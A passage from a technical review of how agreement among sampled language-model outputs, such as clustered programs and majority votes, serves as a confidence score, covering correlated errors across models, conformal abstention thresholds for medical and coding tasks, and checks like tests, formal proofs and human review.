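The very poor program fails on about 1% of inputs and would escape detection with probability 0.12. Most likely, it alone would fall outside the main cluster, which would contain 47 of the 48 programs, a share of 0.98.

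This score would mislead someone who reads it as evidence that the program has no fault, or whose real inputs include many flat triangles, but not someone who will use the program only on random inputs like those tested. Even a program with the circumcircle fault is right on 99.96% of such random inputs.

More testing would have solved the problem here. About 7,150 random inputs have a 95% chance of exposing the circumcircle fault, and a tester who thought to try three points almost in a line, with a suitable radius, might need only a few. Over the full million inputs, the 27 correct programs would form the largest cluster, with a share of 0.56, and the score would correctly indicate serious disagreement.

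### Votes across 224 programming problems

A single specification can't show how common such overlaps are. Nogueira and colleagues had each of 12 models write five programs for every combination of 224 contest-style problems, five programming languages and three kinds of prompt. They discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and about 21 edge cases, such as the largest allowed input.

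To find out how much of the possible benefit a vote delivers, they defined "redundancy effectiveness" in four steps:

1. For a group of programs, calculate the average fraction that pass every test on their own.
2. From each program's failure rate, calculate how likely a majority vote would be to pass every test if the programs failed independently and all tests were equally hard. Subtract the first figure to get the gain expected under independence.
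3. Run the actual vote, score it 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, and subtract the first figure to get the real gain.
4. Add up the real gains over many groups and divide by the sum of the expected gains.

Suppose three programs each fail one of ten tests. None is fully correct, so the starting point is 0. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right on a given test with probability 0.972 and would pass all ten with probability 0.972¹⁰, or 0.75. The real gain is 1 if the programs fail on different tests, because the vote then passes all ten, and 0 if they all fail on the same test. If the vote passes all ten tests in three of ten such groups, the effectiveness is 3 divided by the 7.5 expected under independence, or 0.40.

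Effectiveness was 0.43 for votes among three programs and 0.44 for five, so voting achieved less than half of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. The average fraction of correct results rose only from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. The 0.88 is hard to reconcile with the published counts, in which about 68% of the programs that survived screening passed every test. Averaging by problem could explain some of the gap, but probably not all.

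Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much the failures of pairs of faulty programs overlap. If two programs fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests, the expected number of shared failures by chance is FᵢFⱼ/T. The overlap score is the actual number of shared failures minus the expected number, divided by the standard deviation under chance. The score averaged 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. The researchers take this as a sign that programs fail together more on difficult inputs.

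The scores can't be compared directly, because the highest possible score, √(T − 1), rises with the number of tests, T. Two programs that fail exactly the same tests score 3 when there are ten tests but about 4.4 when there are 21. Dividing the average scores by these maximums gives correlations of about 0.68 on ordinary tests and 0.77 on edge cases, so most of the apparent rise comes from the larger number of edge cases. Both correlations are still high, which means the programs were far from independent on either kind of test.

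Nogueira and colleagues then read about 650 faulty programs for 15 of the problems. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on totals such as the dimensions of a grid when the answer depended on how values were arranged in it. On another problem, many programs used a method that was too slow for large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none.

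### What mixing models adds

Mixing models helped more than mixing languages or prompts. The next table gives the redundancy effectiveness from the same experiment.

| What varies | Three programs, all the same | Three programs, mixed | Five programs, all the same | Five programs, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

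In votes among three programs, all 12 models gained more from adding other models' programs than from adding more of their own. The best partners failed on different tests. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest overlap score of any pair, 0.80, and the highest effectiveness, 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. Two weak models, Ministral 3 and the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder, did worse with a vote among five programs than with a single program.

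Effectiveness measures only the improvement from voting. The most reliable mixed pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, reached a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. As with Gemini on Colombian law, a user who can identify the best model may get more correct answers from it than from a mixed vote.

*Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) pooled programs from several models and chose the one whose code was most similar to the others. This did worse than a naive baseline, and choosing the least similar program did substantially better. The paper calls this a "popularity trap". Code similarity is a poor test of whether programs behave the same way, so the result doesn't show that choosing the largest behaviour cluster would fail in the same way.

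The strongest models in the programming experiment shared fewer failures with other models, whereas accurate models shared more wrong answers on multiple-choice tests. In the programming experiment, two programs shared a failure if both failed the same test, even with different outputs, while Kim and colleagues counted only identical wrong answers. The tasks also differ. On the contest problems, weaker models often made the same simple mistakes, which the strongest models avoided. On multiple-choice tests, the questions that accurate models still get wrong are mainly those that mislead nearly everyone. Nogueira and colleagues also didn't test the largest models of the time, which might share more of their remaining faults.

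A second model can be a useful check on the first even if it is no better. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of multiple-choice questions, and a system answers only when they agree. Suppose also, for the next table, that the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and that when both are wrong they choose the same option 60% of the time, as on Helm.

| Policy | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered |
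|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 100% | 20% |
| Two models agree, with shared errors | 76% | 7.9% |
| Two models agree, with independent errors | 65% | 2.0% |

Agreement cuts the error rate by more than half even though the errors are correlated, but the remaining rate is about four times what it would be if they were independent. Multiplying the two error rates would therefore greatly overestimate the safety of the check.

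### Which shared faults more inputs can expose

For programs, more test inputs are an alternative to more models, but they work only against some kinds of fault.

| Shared fault | Programs without it | Effect of more inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Circumcircle mistake | 30 of 48 | Splits the cluster once an input reveals the fault |
| Method too slow for large inputs | Those of the strongest models | Splits the cluster if the inputs are large and slow runs count as different |
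| Two readings of the rule for comparing angles | Depends on which reading is right | Reveals that the programs disagree, but not which are right |
| The same misreading in every program | None | None |

More inputs help only if some programs in the sample lack the fault. If a fraction q of a model's programs share a misreading, ten programs will all have it with probability q¹⁰, which is 35% when q = 0.9. In the other 65% of cases, at least one program can disagree, but the largest-cluster share will typically stay near 0.9, high enough to pass most thresholds. A user who investigates any disagreement would catch more of these errors than one who looks only at the share.

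Replacing half of the programs with programs from a second model lowers the score only if the misreading is less common among the second model's programs. If half of them contain it, the misreading's share of the combined pool falls from 0.9 to 0.7, but if 90% contain it, the share stays at 0.9.

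## Tests of abstention rules for high-stakes use

If most of a model's programs share a misreading of the task, their wrong answer can score above even a high threshold. Anyone who acts on the score therefore needs to know how high to set the threshold, given the harm a mistake would do, and how many wrong answers will still score above it. Researchers have tested abstention rules on medical questions, health records and programming tasks, mostly with error limits far looser than high-stakes use requires.

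### From a score to a decision

A system with a confidence score can answer, abstain or pass the case to a person. Suppose a right answer is worth one point, a wrong one costs λ points and abstaining is worth nothing. An answer that is right with probability p is then worth p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is above zero when

p > λ/(1 + λ)

*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula, known as Chow's rule, to questions about hospital records. The threshold is 0.5 if a mistake cancels out one right answer, 0.8 if it cancels out four, 0.9 if it cancels out nine and 0.99 if it cancels out 99.

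Being able to refer cases to a person raises the confidence threshold for answering. If a referral is worth v points, after subtracting for the person's time and mistakes, the system should answer only when p exceeds (λ + v)/(1 + λ). With λ = 9 and v = 0.6, the threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.96.

The rule depends on the probability that the answer is right, and the agreement share is often a poor estimate of it. In Ding's audit, gpt-4.1's answers to graduate-level science questions were right only 52% of the time when at least 80% of samples agreed. If a correct answer earns one point and a mistake loses nine, answering in these cases loses 3.8 points on average.

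Song and colleagues estimate p with classifiers trained on transcripts of earlier attempts, not with agreement. Without the classifiers, a GPT-4o agent answered 84% of the questions and got 54% of those right. With the classifiers and a threshold of 0.5, it answered 55% and got 69% of those right. When the penalty for a mistake was nine points, the agent lost about three points per question without the classifiers. With them, it answered almost nothing and scored about the same as a system that refuses every question, which showed that the agent wasn't good enough to use at those stakes.

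### Setting a threshold from labelled cases

A simple way to keep selective risk within a limit is to pick the lowest threshold that does so on a set of labelled cases. Ravuri and Amarasinghe chose their thresholds this way, which favours thresholds that do well on those cases by chance. Conformal methods account for this by using labelled calibration cases to derive an error limit that holds for new cases with a stated probability.

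One of these methods, conformal risk control, requires the risk to change in only one direction as the threshold rises. Selective risk may not do so. If a threshold of 0.8 lets through 100 answers of which 5 are wrong, and a threshold of 0.9 lets through 40 of which 4 are wrong, the stricter threshold doubles the error rate. Learn then Test, a related method by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues, has no such requirement. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, use it as follows:

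1. Choose the highest acceptable selective risk, α, and the acceptable chance, δ, of approving a threshold whose true risk is higher.
2. Collect labelled cases like those the system will face, and fix the list of candidate thresholds in advance. Wang, Wang and Yang use 20, which would answer 5%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the calibration cases.
3. For each threshold, count the n cases that score above it and the E wrong answers among them.
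4. Calculate the chance of E or fewer errors in n cases if the true risk were α. This is a binomial probability, Pr(Bin(n, α) ≤ E).
5. Approve the threshold if this chance is at most δ divided by the number of tests.
6. Of the approved thresholds, use the one that answers the most cases. If there is none, abstain on everything.

Suppose the error limit is 10%, δ is 5% and 200 calibration cases score above a threshold. The threshold passes with up to 12 errors (an observed rate of 6%) if it is the only candidate, but with at most 8 if it is one of 20, because testing more thresholds gives more chances for a lucky result. With a 1% limit, a threshold needs 299 error-free answers to pass if it is the only candidate and 597 if it is one of 20.

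The guarantee holds for any score, since a poor score only reduces the number of questions the system can answer. But it assumes that calibration cases and new cases are independent draws from the same population. Researchers call such guarantees "distribution-free" because they assume nothing about the shape of that population. If a hospital calibrates its system on routine admissions and then uses it in an emergency department, or replaces the underlying model, the guarantee no longer holds. Even when the assumption holds, there is up to a 5% chance that the calibration set produces a threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit.

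### Unanimous answers to medical questions

Wang, Wang and Yang tested this procedure on a medical question-answering system. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, answered each multiple-choice question eight times. If the answers differed, the system retrieved medical texts on the disputed points and asked again, for up to eight rounds. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed in the first round for 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

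No threshold on the agreement share can separate these right and wrong answers, because they all have a share of 1.0. This is partly due to the small number of samples. A model that gives an answer with probability 0.9 will give it in all eight samples 43% of the time, so more samples would probably lower the share for some of the 746 questions.

Over all MedQA questions, agreement after the last round had an AUROC of 0.512, barely better than chance, because the system keeps asking until the answers agree. Its later prompts also include an instruction to answer "towards lower entropy", which encourages agreement. Agreement in the first round, which is the ordinary agreement share, had an AUROC of 0.677. ProbeGuard, the researchers' method, combined 34 features of how the votes developed and reached 0.696, much higher than last-round agreement but only slightly higher than first-round agreement.

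For unanimous answers, ProbeGuard adds two checks. It measures whether the conclusions of the eight explanations imply one another. It also searches for documents that might contradict the answer, then asks the model eight more times with those documents in the prompt. On MedQA, the majority answer then changed for 14.0% of the wrong answers and 4.2% of the right ones. Unrelated documents changed only 1.0% of wrong answers, so the content of the documents mattered. But withholding every answer that changed would remove about 14 wrong answers and 27 right ones, and 12.2% of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

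A finer score combines the fraction of the eight new answers that keep the original choice with how closely the explanations match. Its AUROC on unanimous answers was 0.685. With a risk limit of 15%, the system answered 55.3% of the unanimous questions on average over 50 random splits of the data, and 9.0% of its answers were wrong. This limit is lenient, because answering every unanimous question would have given a 13.4% error rate. The system withheld so many answers partly because it had too few calibration cases to show that it met the limit. With more cases, it answered 89.2%. Under a 10% limit, it answered only 21.9%, even with the extra cases.

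Systems that escalate only when answers differ can't catch unanimous errors. In *MedGuards* (2026), agents look for mistakes in medical text and an arbitration step settles their disagreements. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11.6% of the decisions on whether a text contained an error went to arbitration, compared with 20.2% with GPT-4o-mini. These rates measure how much work escalation creates, but a low rate doesn't mean that the other decisions were right.

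The evidence for ProbeGuard comes from benchmarks, not hospital use. Wang, Wang and Yang tested it only on multiple-choice questions and with models of about 8 billion parameters. They say the next step is to evaluate it with clinicians.

### Rare cases inside an acceptable average

A limit on average risk can hold while the system fails on most cases of one kind. Suppose a system gives every unanimous answer, and 2% of them are to questions like those in MedXpertQA while the rest are to questions like MedQA's. The overall error rate is then

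0.98 × 13.4% + 0.02 × 79.0% = 14.7%

The overall error rate is within a 15% limit, although nearly four in five answers to the expert-level questions are wrong. If those questions concern rare diseases for which mistakes are especially harmful, these errors may cause most of the total harm.

Calibrating each group separately avoids this problem but requires more data. If a hospital has 50 labelled cases of a rare disease and the system gets all of them right, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. Somebody must also identify the dangerous groups in advance. Wang, Wang and Yang set separate thresholds based on how the vote developed, not on medical specialty or severity, so their guarantee could hold even if one specialty had many errors.

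Calibrating each benchmark separately also mattered in their experiments. When they combined MedQA's unanimous questions with those from another medical benchmark, where 17.7% of unanimous answers were wrong, the procedure approved no threshold at any limit they tried.

### Refusing programming tasks

*Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines Learn then Test with behaviour-based clustering. Its system, CodeRefuser, asks a model for 64 programs and 64 tests, clusters the programs and computes a score. The score is either the cluster ratio, which is the share of programs in the largest cluster, or the semantic entropy of the clusters. The system refuses the task if the cluster ratio is too low or the entropy is too high.

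The published entropy formula, like Sharma and David's, wrongly assigns more uncertainty to near-unanimous agreement than to an even split. It gives 2.09 when 63 of 64 programs agree and 0.69 when they split evenly into two clusters.

To filter out invalid inputs before clustering, CodeRefuser discards tests that make many programs crash, then some of the tests that produce the most varied outputs. For example, programs that return the correct Fibonacci number for every valid n may respond differently to a negative n. But a valid test that exposes a fault also produces varied outputs. For the ten median programs, [4, 1, 3, 2] gives more varied outputs than [3, 1, 2], and discarding it would raise the largest-cluster share from 0.6 to 0.9. A cap on the fraction of tests removed limits this risk.

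The guarantee is weaker than it may appear. Zhou and colleagues define a task's risk as the chance that three generated programs are all wrong, and set the limit at 0.2. If half of the programs generated for a task are wrong, its risk is 0.125, so by this definition the model should attempt it, even though a user who takes one program has an even chance of getting a wrong one.

Refused tasks also count as zero risk in the average. If the system refuses 80 of 100 tasks and every program fails on the other 20, the average risk is 0.2 and the guarantee holds, even though every answer is wrong. For accepted tasks, the guaranteed limit on average risk is 0.2 divided by coverage. Zhou and colleagues restate the guarantee as a limit on the risk of each accepted task, but their method controls only the average.

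To test whether a threshold carries over to other tasks, Zhou and colleagues calibrated it on MBPP and applied it to HumanEval. The next table compares this with calibration on HumanEval itself, using the cluster ratio and filtered tests. Precision is the fraction of refused tasks that the model should have refused under the definition above, and recall is the fraction of tasks it should have refused that it did refuse. They leave out recall because a system can inflate it by refusing nearly everything, but it can be estimated from their other figures.

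| Model | Precision, calibrated on HumanEval | Recall, calibrated on HumanEval | Precision, calibrated on MBPP | Recall, calibrated on MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 72% | 68% | 67% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 73% | 43% | 41% | 39% |
| CodeLlama | 92% | 92% | 92% | 91% |
| WizardCoder | 61% | 72% | 72% | 55% |

The researchers report no significant decline, which fits the results for DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama. But Qwen's precision fell from 73% to 41%, and WizardCoder's recall fell from 72% to 55%. Some of this may be due to chance, because the HumanEval test set had only about 66 tasks. Recall matters more than precision for high-stakes use, and under either calibration Qwen accepted more than half of the tasks it should have refused.

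Clustering still did much better than token probabilities. To keep the average risk below 0.2 on MBPP, Qwen had to refuse about 30% of tasks when it used the cluster ratio and more than 80% when it used a score based on token probabilities.

### Thresholds checked with generated tests

*Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (Jeong, Kim and Park, 2025) limits the selective risk directly. Its system generates one program and returns it if its average token log-probability is above a threshold. This score does not use agreement between samples, but the same procedure would work with the largest-cluster share as the score.

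The researchers use tests when they set the threshold. For each calibration task, they fuzz a known correct solution to generate inputs and their correct outputs, then run the model's program on up to 150 of these tests. By default, they count a program as correct if the results give 95% confidence that it passes at least 65% of such tests. This definition is loose enough that the median program that takes the lower middle value could count as correct if two-thirds of the test lists had odd length. In one comparison, GPT-4o's programs passed every test on 48.3% of tasks, and at least 70% of the tests on 57.7%.

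The next table gives the results for programs written by DeepSeek-R1.

| Limit on selective risk | Observed error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 100% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 99.5% |
| 25% | 18.3% | 77.8% |
| 20% | 13.2% | 51.5% |
| 15% | 4.3% | 7.6% |

Lowering the limit from 20% to 15% cut coverage from about half the tasks to fewer than one in ten. The default settings also can't guarantee an error rate below 5%, because the procedure adds 5 percentage points to every estimate to allow for programs that pass by luck. A stricter guarantee would need more tests per program.

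With the error rate limited to 30%, the system answered 33.7% of tasks on APPS, a large benchmark, and the error rate of GPT-4o's programs fell from 43.1% to 22.4%. On HumanEval, the system answered only 16.4% of tasks, even though the error rate when it answered every task was 20.7%, already below the limit. This is probably because HumanEval provided only about 130 calibration tasks, too few to show that the limit held.

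Jeong and colleagues also report higher coverage with a score that averages token log-probability with the results of extra tests. Those tests come from the known correct solution, so this version wouldn't help a user who asks for a program that nobody has written yet.

### The cost of clustering

If each model call produces one program or one input, clustering n programs on m inputs takes n + m calls and n × m program runs. CodeRefuser's 64 programs and 64 tests therefore take 128 calls and 4,096 runs per task. Doubling the number of programs and the number of tests doubles the calls but quadruples the runs. Voting on 64 short answers takes 64 calls and no program runs.

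Slow programs can take up most of the computing time. If every run reached a time limit of five seconds, the 4,096 runs for one task would take 5.7 hours on one processor, or a little over five minutes on 64. Calibrating a threshold on 500 tasks would take 64,000 calls and about two million runs. In tests by He and colleagues, three programs and three inputs worked nearly as well as ten of each, and they need only six calls and nine runs per task.

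Checks on short answers can also be slow. ProbeGuard's search for contrary evidence took a median of 114 seconds per MedQA question, compared with 72 seconds to generate the original answers.

### Programs that change or depend on the outside world

Behaviour-based clustering assumes that a program's behaviour consists of its outputs and depends only on its inputs. Zhou and colleagues restrict their method to deterministic tasks for this reason. Many programs in high-stakes use don't meet this condition.

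Comparing return values can miss differences in side effects. Suppose one program pays an invoice and returns "OK", while a faulty version pays it twice and also returns "OK". Comparing return values would put both in one cluster. To separate them, the test has to record each payment request or compare the state of the accounts after each run. It also has to restore the starting state before each run. Otherwise, the first program may pay the invoice and every later one may report that there is nothing to pay, which would put identical programs in different clusters.

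A program that calculates a patient's age gives different outputs before and after midnight on a birthday. Giving every program the same artificial clock prevents false differences, but testing on only one date can miss real ones. Two programs that treat people born on 29 February differently may agree on every other date, so the test inputs have to include different dates.

Two correct programs that shuffle a list will usually return different orders. Giving both programs the same random seed doesn't solve this if they draw random numbers in a different sequence. A tester can instead check a property, such as whether the shuffled list still contains the same elements, or run each program r times and compare how often each result occurs, which raises the number of runs to n × m × r.

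*External data.* A program that converts currencies may get a different exchange rate each time it requests one. Replaying a recorded response gives every program the same rate, but a program will fail if it sends a valid request that nobody recorded. A simulated service can handle more requests, but if the language model writes both the simulation and the programs, they may all share a wrong assumption about the real service, such as whether it quotes prices in euros or cents, and the programs would then agree in the sandbox but all fail in use.

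### Checks that do not rely on agreement

Catching repeated and shared errors takes information from outside the sample.

| Check | Correlated errors it can catch | Correlated errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with known outputs | Any fault that shows on a tested input | Faults on untested inputs, and mistakes in the expected outputs |
| Formal proof | Any violation of the formal specification, on every input it covers | Misreadings written into the specification |
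| Clarified specification | Shared misreadings of an ambiguous request | Wrong methods, coding mistakes and false beliefs |
| Human review | Misreadings, false facts and faulty methods that the reviewer recognises | Mistakes that the reviewer shares or overlooks |

A single test with a known output can expose an error that every program repeats, as in the median example. But the screening tests in Ron and colleagues' experiment also had known outputs, and 21 faulty programs passed them. The choice of inputs matters as much for these tests as it does for clustering, and the expected outputs need to come from somewhere other than the model that wrote the programs.

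In a formal proof, a person or tool specifies in logical terms what the program must do and proves that it does so for every permitted input, not just chosen test inputs. For the missile-interceptor task, the specification might be that the condition holds exactly when some circle of the given radius contains all three points. A program with the circumcircle mistake could not meet this specification. But if the model that wrote the program also wrote the specification and repeated the mistake there, the faulty program would pass. A proof in exact arithmetic would also miss rounding errors, such as those that arose when programmers compared cosines.

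A system can address misreadings by clarifying the request before sampling begins. *SCARE* (2025), a benchmark of questions about health records, separates questions that the database can answer from ambiguous and unanswerable ones. The system should ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question and refuse to answer an unanswerable one. One of the benchmark's example queries counts patients still in intensive care as "high-risk patients". If ten queries make the same choice, their results agree, but the user may have meant something else. Song and colleagues found that GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, answered a third of the unanswerable questions.

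Human reviewers can in principle catch every kind of error, but seeing the system's answer can make them less accurate. Wang, Wang and Yang cite a randomised trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model cut physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points. Withholding wrong predictions only partly solves this problem. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compares 125 clinicians who saw inaccurate AI predictions with 134 for whom the system withheld them. The second group made more accurate treatment decisions than the first, but slightly less accurate ones than clinicians working without AI. It also had more false negatives (patients who needed treatment but didn't get it), though the increase appeared only among clinicians with no experience of AI. Some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

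If a system refers only low-agreement cases for review, reviewers never see the errors on which all samples agree. Checking a random sample of high-agreement answers would reveal some of these errors. If 2% of 10,000 such answers are wrong, a random sample of 500 will contain ten errors on average, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. The reviewed answers can also serve as new calibration data when the questions or the model change.
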